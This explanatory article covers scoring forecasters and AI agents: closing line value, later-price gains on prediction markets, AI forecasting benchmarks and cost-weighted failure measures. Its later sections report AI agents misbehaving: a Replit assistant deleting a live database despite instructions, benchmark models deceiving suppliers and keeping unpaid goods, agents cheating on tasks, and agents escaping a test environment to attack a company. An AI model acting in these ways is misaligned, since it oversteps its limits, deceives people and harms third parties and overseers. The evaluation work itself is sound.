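Removing the bookmaker's margin is least reliable for big underdogs. Whelan reports that in college basketball the easiest way to get closing line value is to back them early. But their closing odds are so poor that even beating those odds by a lot isn't enough to make a profit.

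Suppose an outsider closes at odds of 10 and the favourite at 1.04, and the outsider's true chance is 7%. A bettor who took odds of 12 has a closing line value of 20% before removing the margin, but loses 16% on average (0.07 × 12 − 1). The margin-free value depends on how the evaluator converts the odds:

| Closing probability used | Outsider's chance | Value of odds of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple division | 9.4% | +13% |
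| Power method | 5.0% | −40% |
| True probability | 7.0% | −16% |

Simple division makes a losing bet look excellent, while the power method exaggerates the loss. With enough past results, an evaluator can avoid choosing a formula by checking how often outsiders at similar closing odds won.

The usual calculation of the bookmaker's margin can mislead in the same way. In *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (2023), Hegarty and Whelan show that average losses on football and tennis bets are consistently higher than this calculation predicts. A bettor may therefore need more closing line value to break even than the quoted odds suggest.

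The bias doesn't always make underdogs the worse bet. Krieger and Shank (2026) compared bets on the winners of American football games in *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?* Staking $110 on every favourite lost an average of $4.53 a game, while staking it on every underdog lost less than one cent. Underdogs with a closing spread of more than three and up to seven points returned 2.17%. The return for one range of spreads could be luck, but the gap between favourites and underdogs suggests that evaluators need to check for bias in each sport separately.

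### Value without forecasting

A bettor can also get closing line value by comparing bookmakers, without predicting anything. When news breaks, Pinnacle may shorten its odds on a team before a slower bookmaker does. A bettor who takes the slower bookmaker's old odds will usually beat that bookmaker's closing odds, because it later shortens its odds too.

Buchdahl examined 952 bets of this kind. In 756 of them, the odds at the slower bookmaker shortened or stayed the same, and the average shortening was 3.94%. He calculates that 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance. To place these bets, a bettor had to compare prices quickly but did not need an opinion about football.

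Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, turned the idea into a complete strategy. They first found that, across 479,440 football matches, the average closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers tracked the results very closely after adjusting for the bookmakers' margin. They then bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average. If the average odds on a team were 2.00, for example, they bet only at odds above 2.22.

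| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds one to five hours before the start | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Live trial without money | 407 | 5.5% |
| Live bets of $50 | 265 | 8.5% |

The long simulation is strong evidence against luck, since random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The two live trials are much weaker evidence. Kaunitz and colleagues calculate that random betting would match or beat their combined result about one time in 11.

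The first row also shows that closing line value depends on whose closing odds the evaluator uses. All the simulated bets in that row were at a bookmaker's own closing odds, so their value against that bookmaker was zero. Their value was large against the average of all bookmakers, and only that comparison showed that the bets were profitable.

An evaluator who wants to know where a bettor's value came from can split it in two:

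1 + margin-free closing line value = (odds taken ÷ fair odds at the time) × (fair odds at the time ÷ fair closing odds)

Suppose one bettor takes odds of 2.10 when the fair odds are 2.00, and the fair odds don't change. Another takes 2.00 when the fair odds are also 2.00, and the fair odds then fall to 1.905. Both bets have a value of 5%. The first bettor found a bookmaker offering better than fair odds, while the second anticipated a change in the market. Only the second part of the formula is evidence of forecasting ability, and even that could come from reacting to news a few minutes before everyone else.

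Bettors may find it hard to make much money from bookmakers that are slow to update their odds. In the live trials, about 30% of the odds that the program displayed had changed by the time Kaunitz and colleagues checked them. A few months after the researchers began betting real money, bookmakers started to refuse their bets or limit the stakes, in one case to $1.25, and the researchers stopped betting. A record of closing line value should therefore include only odds the bettor could get, along with the stake the bookmaker would accept.

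### Skill that closing odds miss

Some skilled bettors have no closing line value. Buchdahl gives the example of people with original forecasting models whom bookmakers like Pinnacle don't yet recognise. The odds don't reflect their information when they bet, and may still not reflect it when the event begins.

The two invented traders show how much this matters. Their contracts have no margin.

| | Edge | Closing line value if the market corrects the price | Closing line value if the price doesn't move |
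|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite buyer | −2.1% | −2.1% | 0% |
| Long-shot buyer | +25% | +25% | 0% |

Closing line value equals the edge and ranks the traders correctly if the market corrects its errors before the start. If the errors persist, an evaluator can't use it to tell the traders apart. Buchdahl expects original forecasters to start showing closing line value as they stake more money and bookmakers learn to follow them. Until then, an evaluator has to rely on results, and would need about 460 bets to detect the long-shot buyer's edge.

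## Closing line value for AI forecasters

Bookmakers stop taking pre-match bets when a match begins, so the closing odds are a forecast made without knowledge of the result. A prediction market usually keeps trading until the answer is known, and its price ends at or near 0 or 1. Comparing the price an AI agent paid with that final price therefore gives no information beyond the agent's profit. If the agent bought at 0.20 and the event happened, both the price change and the profit are 0.80. Closing line value for prediction markets needs to use an earlier price instead.

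### Substitutes for the closing price

The simplest substitute is the price a fixed time after the forecast, such as one week. An evaluator can use it for any question, but has to choose the interval in advance to avoid picking the most flattering one afterwards. If a question settles within the week, its outcome is the later price. The evaluator should keep such questions in the sample, because those like "Will this happen by December?" settle early only if the answer is yes, and dropping them would remove mostly Yes outcomes.

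A single price can reflect one small, careless trade. An average weighted by trading volume is steadier. If 900 contracts change hands at 0.50 and 100 at 0.60, the average is 0.51, even if the last trade was at 0.60. One large buyer can still dominate the average in a quiet market.

For events with a scheduled announcement, such as a central bank's interest rate decision, the last price before the announcement is the nearest equivalent to closing odds. Many questions, such as when a prime minister will resign, have no scheduled announcement to supply that price.

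Some studies instead choose forecast dates by how much of a market's duration has passed. *AIA Forecaster* spaced five dates between each market's opening and its actual settlement, but told the model only the closing date originally posted. This works for research on settled markets but not for quick grades, because nobody knows a market's halfway point until it has ended.

### Later-price gain

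With a fixed interval, the measure is

later-price gain = change in the midpoint price, in the direction of the forecast − half the bid–ask spread

The bid–ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. Subtracting half the spread accounts for the agent buying at the seller's price instead of the midpoint. Exchange fees would reduce the gain further.

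Suppose an agent gives each of two bills a 55% chance of passing this year. Buyers bid 0.39 for the contract on each bill and sellers ask 0.41, so the midpoint is 0.40 and half the spread is 0.01.

| | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint a week later | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Later-price gain | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |
| Profit on a contract bought at 0.41 | −0.41 | +0.59 |
| Market-relative score | −0.14 | +0.16 |

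The forecast on Bill A loses by every measure that uses the result, but the price later rose from 0.41 to 0.52. If 0.52 was the right price, buying at 0.41 was a good bet with a 48% chance of losing. The forecast on Bill B was profitable even though the price later moved against it.

The gain depends only on which side of the price the forecast is on. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a random baseline that is equally likely to state any probability from 0 to 1. Its expected Brier score is one-third, much worse than the one-quarter from always saying 50%. But if prices have no predictable drift, its average gain against the later price is minus half the spread, the same as for any other agent without information.

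To penalise exaggerated forecasts, an evaluator can replace the outcome in the market-relative score with the later price. The forecast of 0.55 for Bill A then scores 0.12² − 0.03², or +0.0135. A forecast of 0.90 would have the same later-price gain but score −0.13.

### Grades within days

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that evaluation results typically arrive a week or more after an agent submits its forecasts. For many questions the wait is much longer. ForecastBench's data questions cover outcomes up to ten years ahead, and some of its market questions settle as late as December 2050.

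The delay means new models cannot be judged right away. Bastani and colleagues found that ForecastBench needs about 50 days of predictions for a reliable estimate, so GPT-5, which first took part on August 31, 2025, could not appear on the leaderboard until October 20. An evaluator using one-week price changes could have graded the August forecasts six weeks earlier, including those on questions that were years from settling.

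### How much noise it removes

In sports betting, comparing a bettor's odds with the closing odds can show an edge in far fewer bets than profit can, because the comparison leaves out the luck of the event. Comparing against a later price on a prediction market has the same advantage only if the market corrects its errors quickly.

Take contracts that cost 0.50, have a true probability of 0.55 and settle after 25 weeks. The variance of the outcome is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. If news arrives evenly, each week accounts for one twenty-fifth of that, which makes the standard deviation of a weekly price change about 10 cents. The sample-size formula used for market-relative scores then gives these results, before trading costs:

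| Measure | Average gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at settlement | 0.05 | about 610 |
| One-week gain, error fully corrected in that week | 0.05 | about 25 |
| One-week gain, error half corrected in that week | 0.025 | about 100 |
| One-week gain, error corrected evenly over 25 weeks | 0.002 | about 15,300 |

In the last row, the one-week price change contains a twenty-fifth of the noise but also only a twenty-fifth of the correction, so the evaluator needs 25 times as many questions as with profit. A longer interval would reduce that number but delay the grades.

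The calculation also assumes unrelated questions, but one surprising poll can move many prices in the same week.

In an experiment reported in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues scored human forecasters without using outcomes. Each score was the squared gap between a person's forecast and a proxy, an estimate that stands in for the outcome. They proved that this score is proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true probability.

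Witkowski and colleagues used the average forecast on each question as a proxy for its outcome, after pushing it towards 0 or 1, so that an average of 70% became 84%. They tested whether scores based on this proxy could predict which of two forecasters would do better on 30 other questions, using 210 pairs from a geopolitical tournament. With four or fewer scored questions, the proxy predicted the better forecaster slightly more accurately than real outcomes did. With 30, it was right an estimated 73% of the time, compared with an estimated 82% for real outcomes.

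The proxy's advantage disappeared because adding questions reduces noise but not bias. The proxy was based on forecasts made in the same week as the ones it was used to grade. A later market price includes more news, so it might work better.

### Gains without better judgement

An agent can gain against later prices by reading the news a few minutes before other traders react. Such gains are valuable to a trader, but they show speed rather than judgement about events months away. The evaluator also has to record the price at the moment of the forecast. The prices in ForecastBench's prompts are ten days old, so an agent measured from them would show gains just by looking up the current price and copying it.

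An agent can also gain by repeating a faster exchange's prices as its forecasts for a slower exchange, whose prices later catch up. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election and found that Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites research in which Polymarket also led Kalshi in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi led in sports. Measuring the agent's gains from the most up-to-date price on any exchange removes most of the gains from copying.

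Agents that trade can move the price themselves. Suppose an agent's purchases push a thinly traded contract from 0.40 to 0.46, at an average cost of 0.43. If nobody else trades that week, the later price is 0.03 above what the agent paid, but the agent couldn't collect that gain because selling would push the price back down. Leaving the agent's own trades out of the later price would help, provided other people traded afterwards. The problem doesn't arise in benchmarks where agents only state probabilities, unless traders see the forecasts and follow them.

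An agent can profit by predicting the crowd's next mistake as well as by predicting the event. If a contract is correctly priced at 0.50 and traders are about to overreact to a poll, an agent that forecasts 0.60 and buys will gain 0.10 by selling when the price reaches 0.60. Holding the contract to settlement would earn nothing on average. Such overreactions occur in Moskowitz's data on American sports, where game results reversed about half of the pregame price movement.

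A developer who trained an agent on later prices would be rewarding it for predicting traders. Evidence from people suggests the choice of target can matter. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), Court and colleagues paid people to predict Australian films' box office revenue, with higher rewards for answers closer to the group's median. The predictions were better than random guesses, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers compared their answers with the true results. The questions differed, and it isn't clear how well participants understood the rewards, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In another study the paper describes, scoring predictions about unlikely events against a proxy improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

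The favourite buyer can also look good between large losses when it is graded against a later price. Its contracts cost $0.97 and fail 5% of the time. If they take 20 weeks to settle and failures are spread evenly, only 0.25% fail in any one week, while the price of the rest rises by about 0.15 cents as the deadline approaches. The average weekly change is a loss of about 0.1 cents, but 100 weekly grades on unrelated contracts have a 78% chance of all being gains before trading costs. The share of forecasts that beat the later price is therefore another win rate, and it also ignores the size of gains and losses.

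### Errors in the later price

Later-price gain, like closing line value, does not reward a correct forecast if the market price stays wrong. Suppose an event has an 85% chance, and the price is 0.75 both now and a week later. An agent that correctly forecasts 85% has a later-price gain of minus half the spread. Its market-relative score is −0.01 when the later price replaces the outcome, whereas copying the price would score zero. The same forecast would have an expected score of +0.01 when scored against the actual outcome.

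Errors of this kind seem to be common in politics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which uses data from Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that political prices are often too close to 50%. The size of the error varies with the subject, the time left until settlement and the size of the trades.

Quick grades would be most useful for questions that take a long time to settle, but the prices on those questions may be the least reliable. According to *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, earlier research found that prices are reasonably well calibrated shortly before settlement but overvalue long shots when the event is far off. If a forecast on a three-year question is graded against the price one week in, that price is still a long-range forecast and may have the same bias.

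An evaluator can use settled questions to estimate the bias in market prices and correct later prices for it. The patterns in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* are regular enough to make this plausible. A five-part description accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration between groups of Kalshi markets, and for 71.5% when the researchers tested it on groups they had left out. But the correction would have to come from similar questions, and few very long-running questions have settled.

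### When models beat the price

For an agent to earn later-price gains through judgement, it has to know something that the current price doesn't yet reflect. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, looked for the point in a market's life when this is most likely. They asked ten language models to forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search. The models didn't see the market price. These are the skill scores of five of them with search, using the price at the time of the forecast as the reference:

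| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +16.7% | +5.9% | −13.6% | −16.5% | −82.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +11.8% | −2.2% | −31.1% | −57.9% | −94.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | +8.5% | −9.5% | −34.4% | −59.5% | −96.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −8.4% | −25.0% | −37.3% | −51.0% | −73.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | −13.2% | −40.1% | −95.5% | −101.8% | −133.4% |

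Four of the ten models beat the market price just after the market opened, and none did from the halfway point on. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model with web search may find public information that the early price doesn't yet reflect, because few people have traded.

The skill score exaggerates the late collapse because it divides by the market's error. An extra Brier error of 0.02 lowers the skill score by 10 percentage points when the market price has a Brier score of 0.20, but by 100 points when that score is 0.02.

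The models' early success may also be partly due to knowledge of later events. The study included only markets that settled after the models' latest stated training cutoff, October 2025, but some had been open for up to 337 days. A model making a forecast as of the day a market opened in early 2025 could have learned in training about months of later events that traders couldn't have known about at the time. This leak would help most at the first forecast date and less towards the end, which is the pattern the study found. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so chance could also account for some of the early lead.

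The models also did best when the price was close to 0.50. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +30% on prices between 0.40 and 0.60 but −69% on prices below 0.10 or above 0.90. Dominus found a similar pattern in 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, where the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the market was least certain. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Gains measured against a later price would be hard to make on those questions, because the price has little room to move in one direction and the spread can exceed the likely change.

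Lee and colleagues recorded the price at all five points, so they could have checked whether prices moved towards the models' early forecasts. They report only how the forecasts compared with the price at the time.

### The 2026 World Cup

Football matches have real closing odds, so no substitute is needed. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. To compare the models with the market, the researchers used the forecasts made with web search two hours before kick-off. The closing odds were the last available before kick-off from 15 to 25 bookmakers per match. The researchers removed each bookmaker's margin and took the median.

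A match has three possible results, a draw or a win for either side, so the Brier score adds three squared errors and runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 |
| Closing odds | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 |
| Average of the seven models' forecasts | 0.507 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 |
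| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 |

Gemini's lead over the closing odds was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly ahead. If the lead were real, confirming it would take roughly 8,000 matches.

Matching the closing odds is still a strong result, since those odds could reflect news from the final two hours, such as team line-ups. But the models may have matched them partly by reading odds. Their explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often when they had web search than when they didn't.

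These scores measure accuracy against the closing odds, which is a harder test than closing line value. Suppose the odds imply a 50% chance a day before the match, a model says 65%, and the closing odds imply 55%. If the true probability is 55%, the model's forecast was less accurate than the earlier odds, but a bet on that outcome at the earlier fair odds would have had a closing line value of 10%. To calculate closing line value for the World Cup forecasts, Schröder and colleagues would also need the odds on offer when each model made its forecast.

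*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) covered the same matches and had four AI assistants place imaginary bets. Their returns ranged from −18.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to +10.3% for Grok. No assistant had a better Brier score than the market.

The profits probably reflect an unusual tournament more than skill. Favourites whose odds implied around a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, and staking $100 on the favourite in every match returned 10.0%. Grok nearly always backed the favourite, while Claude bet against it 58% of the time. Closing line value would have been a useful check because it doesn't depend on how many favourites happened to win. But Ding and colleagues used a single set of odds per match, which were opening odds in the knockout rounds, so they had no later price for comparison.

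The market's Brier score on these 104 matches was 0.469 in their study and 0.498 in LLM-SoccerArena. That difference is larger than the gap between the market and most of the models in either study. The odds came from different sources, and the two research teams may have classified some knockout matches differently, so a model's score in one study can't be compared with the market's score in the other.

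The design of some benchmarks makes closing line value useless as a measure of skill. KellyBench, the Premier League betting test, offers agents only closing odds, so every bet has a closing line value of zero. If the 5.3% margin is first removed from the closing odds by simple division, the value is about −5% for every bet.

### No published results for AI agents

As of early December 2026, no benchmark or paper appears to have reported closing line value or later-price gain for AI agents. The nearest equivalent is in *ForecastBench*, whose 2024 paper describes scoring forecasts on unsettled market questions by their squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once a question settles, the outcome replaces the crowd forecast in this calculation.

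That provisional score rewards agents for copying the price. If the price stays at 0.30, an agent that repeats it has no error, while one that forecasts 0.45 has a squared error of 0.0225 until the market moves or the question settles. Copying is a realistic concern, since GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the price in its prompt on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a point of it. Later-price gain doesn't reward copying, because a forecast equal to the price doesn't predict a move in either direction.

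Researchers could calculate the measure from settled markets without waiting for new ones. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 Polymarket questions as they stood on a past date. Models can search only an archive of Reddit posts written before that date, and all nine models tested were older than the questions. The study compares forecasts with the outcome and with the price on the chosen date. The main test used the day before each market closed, so there was no market price a week later to compare with. But the method also works for earlier dates. If the models made their forecasts several weeks before closing, researchers could check whether the price moved towards the forecasts over the next week, and whether that move was also towards the eventual outcome.

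## Agents whose decisions have no market price

Most AI agents write code, answer customers or do office work, and their decisions have no market price. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, which, like a trader's win rate, doesn't measure the size of gains and losses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy doesn't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a catastrophic action such as deleting files. In one incident they cite, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

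### Expected cost per task

Without a market price, an evaluator has to estimate what each kind of failure costs:

expected cost per task = sum of (probability × cost) over all kinds of failure

Suppose an ordinary failure, such as a task that someone has to redo, counts as a loss of 1. Agent A succeeds 98% of the time, and all its failures are ordinary. Agent B succeeds 99% of the time, but one run in 1,000 ends in a failure that counts as a loss of 500.

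- Agent A: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02
- Agent B: 0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 500 = 0.509

Agent B has the better success rate but about 25 times the expected loss. A test of 300 runs could easily miss this, because Agent B has a 74% chance of getting through them without a disastrous failure. It would then typically have about three ordinary failures, compared with six for Agent A, and would look better on both measures. By the 3/n bound, 300 runs without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of 1%, which would mean an expected loss of 5 per task from disasters. An evaluator can also check the agent's permissions, since an agent that can't delete a database can't cause that loss.

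Losses this uneven are realistic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, describes most failures of AI agents as harmless and a few as catastrophic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a minor incident counts as 1 unit of harm, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 500, the severe incidents account for 89% of the total. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about serious incidents, so the percentages don't show how often agents fail.

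### What a pairwise win rate leaves out

Many tasks, such as designing a presentation, have no single right answer, so evaluators compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. In model arenas, people do this with the answers of two AI models. The share of comparisons a model wins is its pairwise win rate. Leaderboards often convert the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

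expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating lead ÷ 400))

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives ratings of 1,271 for Fable and 1,204 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a test of building interactive 3D scenes. On the usual Elo scale, a 67-point lead means Fable wins about 60% of comparisons with Sonnet. The ratings don't show whether Fable's scenes were slightly or much better, or whether the losing scenes were usable.

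Suppose one model's work is worth $10 more than a rival's on 90 tasks out of 100, and $500 less on the other ten. It wins 90% of the comparisons, but choosing it costs $4,100 over the 100 tasks.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with human professionals by win rate and grades some failures by severity. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the work of seven models with an expert's, without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's 47.6% of the time. All seven date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger.

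Patwardhan and colleagues defend the win rate as a measure that models can't quickly max out, because evaluators can replace the human baseline with stronger models. But the win rate counts every task equally, even though the 220 tasks ranged in value from about $13 to $4,114. The models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer. Longer tasks are usually worth more, so weighting by value would probably have lowered the models' win rates.

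To measure severity, the researchers asked another group of experts to look again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost:

| Verdict on GPT-5's work | Approximate share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Usable, but weaker than the expert's | 48% |
| Unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Catastrophic if used in real life | 3% |
| Better than the expert's after all | 23% |

The win rate counts all of these as losses, although about half were usable work and a few were dangerous. The last row shows how often experts disagree about which work is better.

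The paper also estimates how much a firm would save by letting GPT-5 try each task first. An expert reviews the result and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = model's cost + cost of review + (1 − win rate) × expert's cost

Per task, GPT-5 cost less than $1, a review cost $86 and an expert's work cost $361. With a win rate of 39%, the expected cost is about $307 per task, $54 less than the expert's work alone.

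Patwardhan and colleagues caution that this leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be extremely expensive in some fields. The severity grades allow a rough correction. If 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, then at most about 2% of all its results were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, a catastrophic mistake would get through in one task out of 500. At that rate, an average cost of $27,000 per mistake would cancel the whole saving.

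Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their newer benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in their November 2026 results. Choosing fields this way partly accounts for the stakes, but the benchmark doesn't assign a cost to individual failures.

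### Scores in money

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer was an early attempt to score agents in dollars. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, worth over $1 million in total and up to $32,000 each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, which involved choosing the best technical proposal. That would have earned it about $403,000.

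SWE-Lancer therefore weights successes by their value, but a failure earns nothing, so code that breaks a client's website scores the same as code that has no effect. An agent like Agent B could still score higher on this measure.

Vending-Bench 2 also counts losses. The company Andon Labs gives each model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business, and scores it by the money it has at the end. A bad purchase therefore lowers the score by the amount it loses. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the difficulties include daily fees, dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

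These balances come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and from its September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

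Each average covers only five or six runs. The leaderboard gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, so its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is not meaningful.

The balance also measures only the owner's money. In the September tests, all three new models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The suppliers' losses don't reduce the score, and keeping unpaid goods can raise it. To include harm to other people, an evaluator would have to estimate its cost separately.

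Excessive caution can also reduce profits. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a benchmark in which AI models run a vending machine for a year, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model suspected it was being tested and remembered details of the benchmark's paper. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low balance reflects these missed profits, but it may not show how the model would run a business it believed was real.

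### How often and how badly agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency and severity of failures separately. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One of these, τ-bench, simulates customer service, with agents that issue refunds and change bookings. A language model checked whether the agents broke rules, for example by changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. It rated each violation low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The researchers then calculated

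risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

When a task has several violations, only the worst one counts. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. But each model ran the 26 tasks only five times, for a total of 130 runs, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of appearing.

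The choice of weights also matters. Suppose every failure of Agents A and B breaks a rule, and the evaluator rates the ordinary failures low and the expensive one high:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a failure | 2% | 1% |
| Average severity | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Risk | 0.0050 | 0.0033 |
| Expected cost per task | 0.02 | 0.509 |

Agent B now looks about a third less risky, although it costs 25 times as much. This is because the highest weight is only four times the lowest, while the real costs differ by a factor of 500. Reporting the two figures separately is more informative than multiplying them, because readers can at least see that Agent B's failures are rarer but worse.

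Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

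These rates count each case of cheating once, regardless of how much harm it does. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. If the team had a backup, restoring the file might take a few minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for ways to fool a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

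Very large differences in frequency are still informative. Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so each incident of Astra's cheating would have to be about 64 times as harmful for the total harm to be equal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon differ only by a factor of two, so a modest difference in severity could reverse their order. The rates are uncertain too. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

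Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that even harmless cheating is a warning about what a model may do when more is at stake. In support, Faisal cites Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A cheating rate may therefore help predict the probability of a serious failure, but an evaluator still needs to estimate how much harm the failure would do.

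### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a way to build the cost of errors into a score without pricing each one. It starts from the risk at which a patient would accept treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. As in the earlier flood example, the threshold implies a cost ratio: for this man, missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. With a threshold of t,

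net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. Among the patients the test selects for treatment, true positives have the disease and false positives do not. At a threshold of 5%, a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that net benefit is a proper scoring rule. Net benefit applies to one threshold at a time, while the Brier score averages over all thresholds, as Schervish showed.

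The same formula works for an agent that decides when to ask a person for help. Suppose a customer-service agent handles refund requests. A staff check costs $5 and always detects fraud, while an undetected fraud costs $100. Checking a request is then worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 5%. If an undetected fraud costs only $25, the threshold rises to 20%.

| Policy | Frauds caught | Honest requests checked | Accuracy | Net benefit, 5% threshold | Net benefit, 20% threshold |
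|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient agent | 70 | 50 | 92% | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Strict agent | 95 | 250 | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| Check every request | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| Check no requests | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The lenient agent is the most accurate, and checking nothing is more accurate than using the strict agent. But when an undetected fraud costs $100, the strict agent saves the company the most money, about $7.78 per request against $6.40 for the lenient agent. When an undetected fraud costs $25, the lenient agent saves more.

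### Who decides what a failure costs?

The main objection to scores like these is that somebody has to choose the sizes of the gains and losses. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that these are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. They also differ between users. Deleting a file may do no harm to a company with good backups but ruin one without them. GDPval's "catastrophic" category covers both insulting a customer and giving the wrong diagnosis, which few people would consider equally harmful.

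An evaluator can also choose costs that favour a particular product. In the refund example, the developer of the strict agent could publish only the results at a 5% threshold, and the developer of the lenient agent only those at 20%.

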